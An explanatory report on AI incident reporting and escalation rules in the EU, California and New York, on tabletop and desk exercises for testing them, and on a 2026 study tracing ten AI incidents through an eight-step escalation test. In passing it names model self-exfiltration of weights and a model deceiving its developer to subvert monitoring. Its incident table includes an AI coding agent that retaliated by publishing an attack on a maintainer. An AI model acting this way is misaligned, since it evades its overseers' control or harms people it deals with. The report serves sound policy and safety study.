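# Tabletop walkthroughs of AI incidents as a test of reporting and escalation rules

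## Reporting rules for AI incidents and the exercises that test them

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through their response to an unfolding scenario, with a guide and without operating any real systems. Hospitals, nuclear operators, armed forces and city governments have run such exercises for decades to learn whether a written plan works before they need it. A walkthrough is narrower, with a group or a couple of analysts applying one written rule to one incident, step by step. Both methods have recently come into AI policy because governments have begun to pass laws that require AI companies to report serious incidents to an authority, and those laws have almost no public track record.

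Legislators wrote these duties before any company had filed a report under them. Phrases such as "loss of control" or "serious harm" seem clear in a statute but may prove impossible to apply when an engineer has an odd log file, no confirmed victim and perhaps a deadline that has already started to run. Outsiders will learn little from real reports for a while, because the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and the state's emergency office does not have to produce its first anonymised summary until 1 January 2027. An exercise can test the rules sooner. Its organisers follow a real or invented incident stage by stage and ask whether it would have triggered the rule, on what evidence and when.

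### Incidents, hazards and near misses

In May 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published definitions that much of the field has adopted. It defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harms covered are injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

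Suppose a hospital system recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug. If a nurse gives the dose and the patient falls ill, that is an incident. If a pharmacist spots the error after the syringe is filled and nobody is hurt, the event is a near miss, a kind of hazard in which people narrowly avert serious harm. The difference matters because most reporting laws apply to harm that has already happened, and usually the harm must be serious. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024), which compares the OECD's terms with those of the European law, identifies assessing the threshold for serious harm uniformly as a key problem.

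A reporting rule requires someone to tell an authority about an incident within a set time. An escalation rule determines when an incident must pass to a higher level, such as senior management, a national government or other countries. One statute often contains both. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 73*, as amended to July 2026), a company reports to a national authority, which must notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted. California's SB 53 allows, but does not require, the state's Office of Emergency Services to pass a developer's report on to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. For escalation within companies, SB 53 requires the largest developers to run an anonymous channel for staff concerns about catastrophic risk and to share those concerns with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

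Reporting and escalation rules both need a trigger, the event or condition that activates them. Most also have a threshold, the amount or degree at which the trigger counts as met, such as a number of deaths, dollars or days.

### The European Union

The AI Act uses one definition of a "serious incident", in Article 3(49). The European Commission (2025) opens its draft guidance on reporting with it: an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any one of four results. They are

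- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This list sets no minimum number of people harmed or amount of money lost, and one death is enough. For harm to health, infrastructure, property or the environment, whoever applies the rule has to decide what "serious" means, but the item on fundamental rights does not contain that word.

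Article 73 obliges providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report such incidents. This legal category covers uses such as hiring and law enforcement, as well as AI built into regulated products. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or, where applicable, the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident. If someone has died, the limit is 10 days, and the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link. The limit is two days for disrupted infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement" (roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states). A company in doubt can send an incomplete first report and fill in the rest later. After reporting, it must investigate, but it must tell the authorities before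 altering the system in a way that could spoil a later inquiry into the causes.

A company has to determine both whether its system caused the harm and when somebody first knew of it. For example, a hospital may know on Monday that a patient was hurt, but the software's maker may not learn until Friday that its product was involved.

The report normally goes to the market surveillance authority (the national product-safety regulator) of the country where the incident happened. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, changed this for some companies. Under its new Article 75(1a), which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces from the official text, a provider reports to the Commission's AI Office instead if it built both the high-risk system and the general-purpose model underneath, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine.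 The first case has exceptions, such as AI in regulated products and in critical infrastructure, which stays with the national authorities.

The Omnibus did not formally postpone Article 73, but it probably delayed the article's practical effect. The amendment delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, while Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the article starts to apply. However, the delayed sections include Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. In a presentation to national delegations, preserved in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission explained that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, and that duties elsewhere in the Act that depend on that status "do not yet have practical effect". The Commission was discussing the proposal, not the final law, and its example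 was Article 86. Applying this reasoning to Article 73 is therefore an inference, but a fairly safe one, since the final text delays the same sections and Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems.

On that reading, Article 73 has applied since August 2026 but does not yet bind anyone. It will bind the first providers from 2 December 2027 and makers of regulated products that contain AI from 2 August 2028. Even then, the Omnibus exempts most systems already on the market before those dates unless their makers significantly change the design. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not put a draft out for comment until 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Anyone who tests Article 73 in an exercise before late 2027 is therefore practising for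 a future duty.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", in practice the most capable models on the market, to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". According to the European Commission, the duties on general-purpose models apply from 2 August 2025, with two more years for models that were already on sale. The Act excludes systems and models that a developer builds and uses only for scientific research, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

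The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 and companies sign voluntarily, sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Signatories promise a first report within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company then updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The five-day category, which has no counterpart in Article 73, expressly includes the theft of model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its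 own weights out.

### California

SB 53 came after a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives its starting date as 1 January 2026. It binds "frontier developers", those who have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident", a term with four forms:

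- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and the loss causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a material increase in catastrophic risk.

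The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to the appropriate authority, which may be the police. On the form, the developer gives the date, describes the incident briefly in plain language, states whether it arose from the developer's internal use of the model, and explains why it legally qualifies as a reportable incident.

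Under California law, a developer must report stolen model weights only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The reporting duty, in section 22757.13(c) of the Business and Professions Code, relies on the definition in section 22757.11(d), which sets that condition. Commentators disagree about whether property damage is also enough, and some cite section 1107 of the Labor Code, whose definition adds damage to, or loss of, property. But that section belongs to the law's whistleblower protections, and its definition only determines who counts as a "covered employee", namely staff whose job involves the risk of such incidents. In Europe, a theft of weights that hurts nobody would fall in the Code of Practice's five-day category.

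Readers also sometimes confuse SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident with the 50 casualties in its definition of "catastrophic risk". The law defines that term as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Stolen weights and loss of control are reportable if even one person is injured. Deception by the model is reportable if it demonstrably increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. This deception rule is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring developers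 to report near misses.

The remaining case, a materialised catastrophic risk, is ambiguous. The definition specifies how large the risk must be, but not how much harm must result. If an autonomous cyberattack could foreseeably have killed hundreds of people but injured three, lawyers could argue either way about whether a catastrophic risk had materialised.

The 24-hour rule applies to a critical safety incident that poses an imminent danger, so the event must already meet one of the four definitions. Stolen weights or loss of control qualify only if someone has already been hurt, so in those cases the faster deadline can only help prevent further injuries. A deceptive model is the clearest case in which the 24 hours could start before anyone is hurt. Every frontier developer must report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to do so, up to $1 million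 per violation.

### New York, and the position in December 2026

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows California's approach but sets a shorter reporting deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that it has occurred, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Determining that an incident has occurred comes later than becoming aware of it, so a company could in principle delay the deadline by investigating slowly.

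| Rule | Who reports to whom | Time limit | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities or the AI Office | 2, 10 or 15 days from awareness | Applies on paper since 2 August 2026; in effect from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days for signatories | In force since 2 August 2025; from 2 August 2027 for older models |
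| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if danger is imminent | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers, to the state | 72 hours from determination | Not yet in force; starts 1 January 2027 |

### The kinds of exercise

The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's general doctrine for exercises, separates exercises in which people talk from those in which they act. The first group includes tabletop exercises and games, in which teams make moves and deal with the consequences. The second includes drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises. The agency does not list the desk walkthrough, since it needs no participants.

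A single hypothetical case is enough to show how the reporting rules differ. Thieves copy the weights of a frontier model from a Californian developer. Two days later, someone uses the copy to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient is harmed.

In a desk walkthrough, analysts compare these facts with the text of SB 53. They can see that the theft alone was not reportable and that the injury made it so. They will probably argue about whether the injury "results" from the theft, since a second person committed a crime in between, and about whether the developer "discovered" the incident when it noticed the theft or when it heard about the patient. The exercise tests the law's wording and takes a few days. The analysts can repeat it with 20 other incidents, or with the same incident and one fact changed.

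A tabletop exercise puts the developer's head of security, a lawyer, a press officer and an executive in a room, and a facilitator describes the incident to them in stages. The exercise tests the people and the arrangements between them, including who has the authority to decide that the event qualifies, whether lawyers and engineers interpret "loss of control" the same way, and whether anyone knows which agency to call when the deadline is 24 hours. However, participants only say what they would do, so the exercise may not reveal that someone who plans to call the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have the number.

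A drill tests one function by having people perform it for real. For instance, the duty officer might send a test report through the state's channel at three in the morning. The decision to report is made before the drill begins, so the drill tests only the channel and the officer's ability to use it, not the officer's judgement. In a functional exercise, several teams run their actual coordination centres in real time while the organisers simulate events in the field.

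A full-scale exercise runs in real time and brings in the other organisations, here the hospital, the police, the state and the developer, with their own staff and equipment. It is expensive and takes months to prepare, but it can test whether the hospital traces the attack to a stolen model and tells somebody, which planners of cheaper exercises mostly have to assume. The developer can discover the injury only if this happens, and its 15 days start when it discovers the incident.

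## How a walkthrough tests a rule, and how to score it

Official guidance on exercises is mostly about emergency plans, such as those for a flood or a ransomware attack. Most of its procedure also works for testing a reporting rule, but such a test needs extra steps and a way to score the answers.

The two fullest guides, both American, are the Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA) *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (2006), which covers computer incidents. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a free online tool, Exercise in a Box, with materials for planning, running and following up an exercise. It covers the main cyber threats, according to the NI Cyber Security Centre's *Exercise in a Box*. The discussions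 in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Exercise in a Box* last 30 to 120 minutes and come with a sheet for the note-taker. A company could use such a pack to practise handling a break-in, but it would have to write its own cases to learn whether the break-in is reportable under SB 53. NCSC's *Effective steps to cyber exercise creation* offers nine steps for doing so.

### Preparing the cases

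The organisers begin by settling on one text of the rule, including its version and definitions. The Digital Omnibus changed where some companies must report under Article 73, so two teams could reach different answers only because they used different versions of the AI Act. Splitting the rule into questions also helps, because when two assessors disagree about an incident, the organisers can see which question they answered differently. SB 53's provision on stolen weights, for example, becomes four questions, about the company's status, the theft, the injury, and whether the injury resulted from the theft.

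They should also decide at this point how to score the walkthrough. NIST advises organisers to write the evaluation criteria in advance so that the data collector, who takes notes, knows what to record. In FEMA's doctrine, a performance target names a task, its size and a time limit. One sample objective gives the staff of an imaginary city 15 minutes to alert the public to a chemical spill. For a reporting rule, the target might be that the duty team decides whether an incident qualifies under the rule within a day of an engineer's first message, and names the clause that settles it.

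The choice of incidents matters more when testing a rule than in ordinary training. If every case is a disaster, a rule that requires companies to report everything will get full marks. FEMA asks for plausible, realistic and challenging scenarios, which suit exercises meant to stretch the participants, but a test of a rule also needs borderline cases, minor incidents such as a brief outage, and false alarms such as a worrying log entry caused by a badly set clock. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (Scala, 2026) proposes an exercise for analysts of online manipulation that includes boundary cases. These include a financial panic and a protest whose members coordinate in public, to check that analysts don't mistake ordinary crowds for a covert campaign. Scala has not yet run the exercise.

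Hand-picked cases are unrepresentative even when some of them are dull, because organisers choose from incidents they have heard about, and journalists don't write about dull faults such as badly set clocks. To reduce this problem, organisers can draw some cases at random from a company's own log, add borderline cases by hand, and score the two groups separately. The random cases will represent that log, but they will miss any incident that nobody logged.

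Next, the organisers draw each incident pathway (the sequence from first cause to final harm) and mark who could know what at each stage. The table does this for the hypothetical theft of weights and attack on a hospital, and adds some invented details.

| Day | What happens | Who could know | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Thieves copy the weights | Nobody yet | A trace in the server logs |
| 1 | An engineer notices a large outgoing transfer | The developer's security team | Size and destination, but not the contents |
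| 2 | Somebody uses the copy to attack the hospital, and a patient suffers an injury | Hospital staff | Failed computers and a medical record |
| 9 | Investigators find signs of the developer's model | The hospital and its investigators | Fragments of code |
| 12 | The investigators write to the developer | The developer | An email |

Nobody at the developer knows about both the theft and the injury until day 12. SB 53's 15-day period therefore ends on day 16 if it starts with the engineer's observation, and on day 27 if it starts with the email. The pathway shows this difference before the walkthrough begins.

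The largest assumption in a walkthrough is that somebody detects the incident. The exercise usually starts with a facilitator telling the engineer about an odd transfer, but a real engineer might be on holiday, or the company might not keep the logs. A rule could lead to the right decision in every case discussed and still produce no reports in practice. Organisers can partly address this by releasing some evidence only to participants who ask for it. *Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain* (Hays and White, 2024) gives an example in which, if nobody orders a sweep of the network, the attacker's second foothold stays hidden and that part of the planned discussion never takes place. This tests whether people look in the right places once they know that something is wrong. Finding out whether the company's alarms would have gone off in the first place requires a technical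 test, however well the discussion is designed.

### Running the exercise

The organisers usually turn the pathway into injects, pieces of new information that participants receive at planned moments, perhaps as an email or a news article. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 14 academic papers on exercises in computer operations and security. Eight described the format in enough detail, and in seven of those the participants worked through a series of injects they had not seen before. The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program's *Situation Manual* (2020) has a template for a participants' handbook in which each module opens with an update on events in the period it covers. Groups then discuss the update separately, and a spokesperson for each reports to the whole room. In a test of a reporting rule, each inject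 should match one stage of the pathway and go only to the people who could have known about it.

NIST recommends short scenarios because participants given long ones spend their time dissecting the story. But a reporting threshold can depend on a small fact, such as whether the patient's injury was bodily. The scenario can be short as long as it includes the facts named in the rule or deliberately omits them. A participant who asks for a missing fact has found that the rule requires evidence the company may not have.

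Releasing the evidence in stages is also the main protection against hindsight. Someone who knows that the theft ended with an injured patient will find the first log entry more alarming than the engineer did at the time. Participants can't know the ending of an invented incident, but they may recognise a famous real one, and the organisers can only disguise its names and setting. The writer of the injects always knows the ending and may pick details that point to it. A second writer can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by adding false leads and irrelevant facts.

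At each inject, everybody classifies the incident in writing before anybody speaks, because if the company's top lawyer speaks first, an engineer's doubts may never reach the notes. Ordinary tabletop exercises are less strict. FEMA describes a group that talks through problems and may reach a resolution. NIST says that organisers usually seat people away from their teammates to encourage independent thinking, but participants still talk from the start. NIST also suggests separate exercises for senior and operational staff before a joint one, which lets operational staff first give their views without senior staff present. After the discussion, each participant classifies the incident again. The first answers show how clear the rule is to people reading it alone, and the second come closer to how the organisation would really decide.

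The record for each stage needs an answer (report, don't report or can't tell), the words of the rule that settled it and the evidence behind it. The reasons matter because participants can give the same answer for different ones. One participant might report the hospital case because of the stolen weights, and another because she thinks a catastrophic risk has materialised, so they may disagree about the next incident. Scala would also have participants list alternative explanations, give their confidence and state what evidence would change their assessment, which often leads them to the threshold. The organisers should also record how many minutes people spend deciding at each stage and the day in the story when they first say "report", which can be compared with the legal deadline.

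Few published exercises collect anything like this. Of the 14 papers that Vykopal and colleagues reviewed, three discussed assessing participants, and only one of those proposed a structured method, in which observers score behaviour on five aspects, including timeliness and accuracy. Six discussed evaluating the exercise itself, but none reported a specific research method for doing so. The reviewers included only papers with an educational purpose, so they may have missed exercises that organisations ran purely as tests. Even so, when someone claims that an exercise "validated" a plan, the evidence was probably a conversation.

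A tabletop exercise also puts less pressure on participants than a real incident would. FEMA wants facilitators to remind them that they are deciding in a no-fault environment, so that they speak frankly. A real report may bring an investigation, a lawsuit or a lost customer, but a report in the exercise won't, so participants will probably report more readily than they would at work. The organisers can ask someone to play a sales director whose largest contract closes tomorrow. The group will then hear the commercial argument, but no real contract will be at risk.

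Time pressure is easier to imitate. Vykopal and colleagues note that exercises flood trainees with messages to simulate the stress of an emergency. A visible clock and injects that interrupt the discussion also help. These methods can't reproduce a second night without sleep or a deadline that falls during a product launch.

Once the group has classified the original case, the organisers run structured variants, copies of the incident with one fact changed. They show which fact the answer depends on. For the stolen weights, the answers under two of the rules would look like this, assuming that the developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice:

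| Fact changed | SB 53, provision on stolen weights | Code of Practice, theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reportable if the injury "results" from the theft | Reportable within five days |
| The attack stops the hospital's billing and hurts nobody | Not reportable | Reportable within five days |
| Police recover the copy before anyone uses it | Not reportable | Reportable within five days |
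| The attacker uses another company's model, and the stolen copy plays no part | Not reportable | Reportable within five days |

The answer under the Californian rule changes whenever the injury, or its link to the theft, is removed from the case. To find where the answer under the Code changes, the organisers would have to alter the theft itself, for instance by making the download fail halfway. They should mix the variants in with other cases or give them to different groups, since people who see two versions together will notice the changed fact and guess that it matters.

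The facilitator and the note-taker hold a debrief straight after the discussion, and the organisers then write the after-action report. FEMA has evaluators compare what happened with what should have happened under the current plans, look for the root cause of any difference, and propose corrective actions, each with an owner and a deadline. In a test of a reporting rule, different causes need different fixes. If participants disagreed about what "results" means, the regulator needs to issue guidance. If they couldn't answer because the company keeps its logs for only a week, the company needs to keep them longer. A participant who misread a clear sentence needs training. The company can change its log retention and training itself, but its findings about the wording are of little use until they reach someone who can change the rule.

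### Measuring agreement

Private answers let the organisers measure how far two people agree on what the rule means. The numbers below are invented. Two assessors each judge the same 20 incidents:

| | Second assessor reports | Second assessor declines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor reports | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| First assessor declines | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 14 incidents out of 20, or 70%. Some of that agreement is luck. The first assessor reports 60% of incidents and the second reports 50%, so if both were answering at random at those rates, they would both report 30% of the time (0.6 × 0.5) and both decline 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5). That gives 50% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa expresses how much of the remaining distance the assessors covered:

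kappa = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. With so few incidents the estimate is rough, and its approximate 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.8. The six disputed incidents are more informative than the kappa. In four of them, only the first assessor would report the incident, which may mean that she reads the threshold as lower. Her written reasons should show which word she reads differently.

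Correcting for chance matters most when nearly all the incidents are routine. When Vykopal and colleagues chose their papers, two of them separately screened 140 candidates, agreed to keep nine, and disagreed about seven. They agreed on 133, or 95%, but because both rejected almost everything, they would have agreed on most papers by chance. Their score on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, was 0.69. They called that substantial and settled the disputed papers by discussion. Public health researchers have measured agreement in a similar way among national officials who must decide when to notify the World Health Organization.

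High agreement does not make the assessors right. Two lawyers from the same firm may share the same mistake.

### Counting misses and false alarms

A miss is a reportable incident that the rule fails to catch, and a false alarm is an incident that the rule catches but that isn't reportable. To count either, the organisers need a correct answer for each case, and for a new statute there often isn't one. For example, no court has said what it means for an injury to "result" from a theft of model weights. Evaluators of scored drills at nuclear plants have a standard to mark against, but organisers of AI exercises will often have to create their own. A panel of lawyers and engineers can write reference answers beforehand and seal them, and the organisers can ask the regulator for its view. If the panel disagrees on a case, the organisers should mark it as disputed and leave it out of the count.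 The score then measures agreement with the panel, which is useful but doesn't show that the answers are correct.

Organisers need to keep a second reference answer separate from the first. One is used to check whether the assessors applied the text as written, and the other to check whether the text covers the incidents it should. Under SB 53, an assessor who declines to report a harmless theft of weights has applied the law properly. Someone who thinks every such theft should be reported to the state would count the same case as a miss by the law.

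Small exercises give only a rough estimate of how often a rule misses. Suppose organisers draw 10 reportable incidents at random and the rule catches all 10. If its true miss rate were 26%, the chance of this would be 0.74 to the power of 10, or about 5%. The result is therefore compatible with a rule that misses up to about a quarter of reportable incidents (a one-sided 95% bound). A single miss in the 10 would raise the bound to about 39%. Lowering it to 5% would take 59 reportable incidents with no misses. Ten is a realistic size for a desk study, and one study of escalation traced 10 AI incidents. The calculation works only for cases drawn at random, so hand-picked cases give no valid bound.

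Even a rule that classifies most events correctly can produce mostly false alarms, because harmless events vastly outnumber serious ones. For example, a company might log 10,000 unusual events in a year, of which 100 are reportable. If its rule catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, the authority receives 90 true reports and 990 false ones. Only one report in 12 is genuine, and 10 reportable incidents go unreported. If an official needs two hours for each false report, those reports take up about a year of one person's work.

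An exercise can hide this completely. If organisers test the same rule on 10 reportable incidents and 10 harmless ones, it will catch nine of the reportable incidents and wrongly flag one of the harmless ones. Nine of its 10 reports are then correct, and the rule looks excellent. Testing only a few harmless cases also can't rule out a high false-alarm rate. A rule that raises no false alarm in 10 of them could still have a rate of 26%, which would mean more than 2,500 false reports in the company above. Organisers should therefore report the two error rates separately and then apply them to a realistic mix of events. Whether 990 false reports are too many depends on what the authority does with them. Skimming a short form takes little time, and some of the false alarms will be near misses that the authority would like to know about.

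### Language models as players

Running 59 cases with a group of lawyers and engineers would be very expensive. Hays and White estimate that one exercise run by an outside security firm costs $30,000 to $50,000, and note that the US cybersecurity agency's materials suggest at least three months of planning. They propose using a language model as facilitator or auditor, which would allow "micro-tabletops" in which a single engineer practises every week on the systems she is responsible for. They illustrate the idea with sample prompts.

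Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, went further and used language models as players. In their open-source program, Snow Globe, one model moderates and others play, each with an optional written persona. A "lawyer" is more likely to raise legal compliance, and a "data scientist" to ask about the training data. They used it to run HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise in which participants draw a random AI incident, followed by a series of random injects. A single model stood in for the whole group and finished in under a minute, while a small human group may need 20 minutes or more.

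They also ran a crisis between two invented countries 20 times with each of three combinations of leaders. Armed conflict broke out in one run when both leaders had instructions to avoid war at all costs, in four when one was a hawk, and in 14 when both were. Changing the leaders is a structured variant applied to the players, and it showed that their personas affected the outcome. Hogan and Brennen warn against relying heavily on the raw probabilities, and they did not compare the models' play with that of people in the same exercise. The large improvement in models since 2024 does not make up for the lack of that comparison.

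When testing a reporting rule, a model is most useful before the human exercise. It can apply a draft rule to hundreds of variants of the scenario overnight, find the sentences that lead to different answers on different runs, and write injects for the exercise. It can't show whether this company's engineer would notice the transfer, or whether her manager would let her call the state. Because 20 runs of one model share the same training, they aren't equivalent to 20 assessors, and a high kappa between them mostly measures how consistent the model is.

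If a model's training data includes news coverage of a real incident, its answers may reflect how the incident ended, whatever order the injects come in. To avoid this hindsight, organisers need an invented case or a model whose training data stops before the incident began.

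## Ten AI incidents traced through an eight-step escalation test

In early 2026, six researchers traced each of ten AI incidents through a written escalation rule, in a desk walkthrough with no outside participants. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) states that nobody had previously tested such criteria against real incidents. Five of the researchers belonged to an AI governance taskforce at Arcadia Impact, and the sixth, Caio Machado, to The Future Society, a policy organisation. They wrote a long version of the paper in April and a shorter one in May for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The two versions differ in places that affect the results.

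They used their own rule, which decides whether an incident needs an international response. That is a narrower question than whether a company must report it to a national authority. Each incident ends in one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate, "alert" means that they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means that no international response is needed, though the incident can still be grave for the country where it happened.

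For each incident, the researchers asked whether the rule would have triggered escalation, at which step, and on what evidence, given what was available at different times. They then ran structured variants.

### The eight steps

The authors collected 27 considerations from AI laws, incident databases and the rules of other fields, such as banking and public health. They kept nine, folded nine more into those, and rejected the rest. They rejected the intent behind an incident, for example, because people rarely know it at the start, and because the World Health Organization's rules apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. The result has eight steps, one of them in two parts. In the long version they work like this:

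1. Was AI a causal factor? The assessor answers yes or no and rates their confidence as high, medium or low. After a yes, the incident moves on at any level of confidence. A no with high or medium confidence leads to a discard. If confidence is low, the incident stays open while someone gathers more evidence.
2. Is the system in scope? Some laws exclude military or national-security uses, but the authors propose no exclusions.
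3. Has one of three immediate triggers occurred? They are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; the theft of a dangerous model's weights when nobody has confirmed containment; and a developer's inability to confirm that it can correct or shut down its system. Any of them escalates the incident, even if no harm has followed.
4. Is the incident part of a pattern? The assessor looks for an earlier incident with the same root cause. The time window is about 30 days for a shared technical cause, such as the same model or dataset, 60 days for a similar setting or group of users, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different models. Related incidents move on as one cluster, and the assessor adds up their harm.
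5. Has harm occurred, and how severe is it? Step 5a checks for harm in any of ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. Step 5b uses a five-level scale, from negligible to catastrophic. Level 4 or 5 in any single category escalates the incident.
6. Does the spread of harm require international coordination? Confirmed harm in two or more countries escalates the incident. So does harm that is still spreading across borders, if another country must act to contain it or if it is irreversible. Otherwise, harm that is spreading across borders leads to an alert.
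7. Does irreversible harm have consequences abroad? This step is for incidents that have stopped spreading but have done permanent damage that affects other countries.
8. Was there a near miss? If people narrowly averted harm of level 4 or 5, and the same failure could affect other developers or countries, the outcome is an alert. Everything else ends in a discard.

In the earlier example of the stolen weights, the incident could escalate at step 3, when the developer discovered the theft, rather than only after the injury that SB 53 requires.

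The flowchart begins with the words "Incident detected", so the test doesn't assess whether anyone would have noticed the incident. Time to detection was considered as a factor but rejected because it is a property of the monitoring, not the incident.

Escalation at any step ends the assessment, so each escalation should result from a single step. In the short version, an incident that reaches level 4 instead escalates only if it also spreads across borders, and a less severe incident with cross-border relevance gets an alert.

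### The ten incidents

The authors chose incidents to cover the four high-risk areas in the EU's Code of Practice, which are weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. They also included some newer types of incident, such as failures involving many AI agents. Every incident except the ricin plot is in the AI Incident Database, a public collection. The table shows which step settled each case, as reported in the appendix of the long version.

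| Incident | What happened | Step that settled it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cyber-espionage | A group linked to China used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against critical infrastructure in several countries | Severity | Escalate |
| 2. Sexualised deepfakes | Users of X made images of real people, including minors, with xAI's Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour | Cross-border spread | Escalate |
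| 3. Moltbook database | A platform for AI agents left its database exposed | Near miss | Alert |
| 4. Psychological harm from chatbots | Users of several chatbots suffered delusions, hospitalisation or death | Cross-border spread | Escalate |
| 5. Retaliation by an agent | An AI coding agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Near miss | Alert |
| 6. Alleged ricin plot | Indian authorities disrupted an alleged terror plot; the role of AI is unknown | AI causation | Discard |
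| 7. Military targeting | Israeli forces reportedly used two AI systems to select targets in Gaza | Scope | Discard |
| 8. School shooting in Canada | OpenAI allegedly did not alert police after its systems flagged violent chats with the later attacker | AI causation | Discard |
| 9. Russian influence campaign | Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, funded fake news sites and AI-made articles and videos | Severity | Escalate |
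| 10. Poisoned training data | A GRU-linked network of more than 280 websites spread propaganda for AI models to absorb | Severity | Escalate |

Of the ten incidents, five were escalated, two produced alerts and three were discarded. Two of the five escalations concern the same operation, since the poisoned training data is part of the Russian influence campaign. The poisoned data was assessed separately because its harm can continue without the people who started it. A model that has absorbed the propaganda can repeat it to users and so feed it into later training data.

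### The exposed Moltbook database

In January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz got into Moltbook's database in under three minutes. It held about 35,000 email addresses, thousands of private messages and around 1.5 million API tokens, which let a program act for an account. An intruder could have impersonated other people's AI agents, some of which had permission to use financial instruments. Moltbook secured the database within hours of hearing about the problem.

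Gomez and colleagues let the incident past step 1 with only low to medium confidence, because it lies on the boundary between an AI incident and an ordinary security fault. It met none of the immediate triggers and had no known predecessor. They rated the harm to privacy and finances at level 2 or 3, and answered no on cross-border spread and irreversible harm. At step 8 they decided on an alert, because they judged that a malicious intruder could have caused harm of level 4 or 5 and that other agent platforms might have the same weakness.

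The paper includes two variants of the incident. In one, Moltbook has more users and its agents have wider permissions, and the incident escalates on severity and cross-border spread. In the other, someone uses the tokens to make financial transactions, and it escalates on severity, with partly irreversible losses as a further reason. The second variant shows that the outcome depends on whether anyone exploited the weakness. The first is harder to interpret because it changes two facts. Step 5b measures harm that has happened. A leak affecting more people is a bigger breach of privacy, but wider permissions add only potential harm until an intruder uses them.

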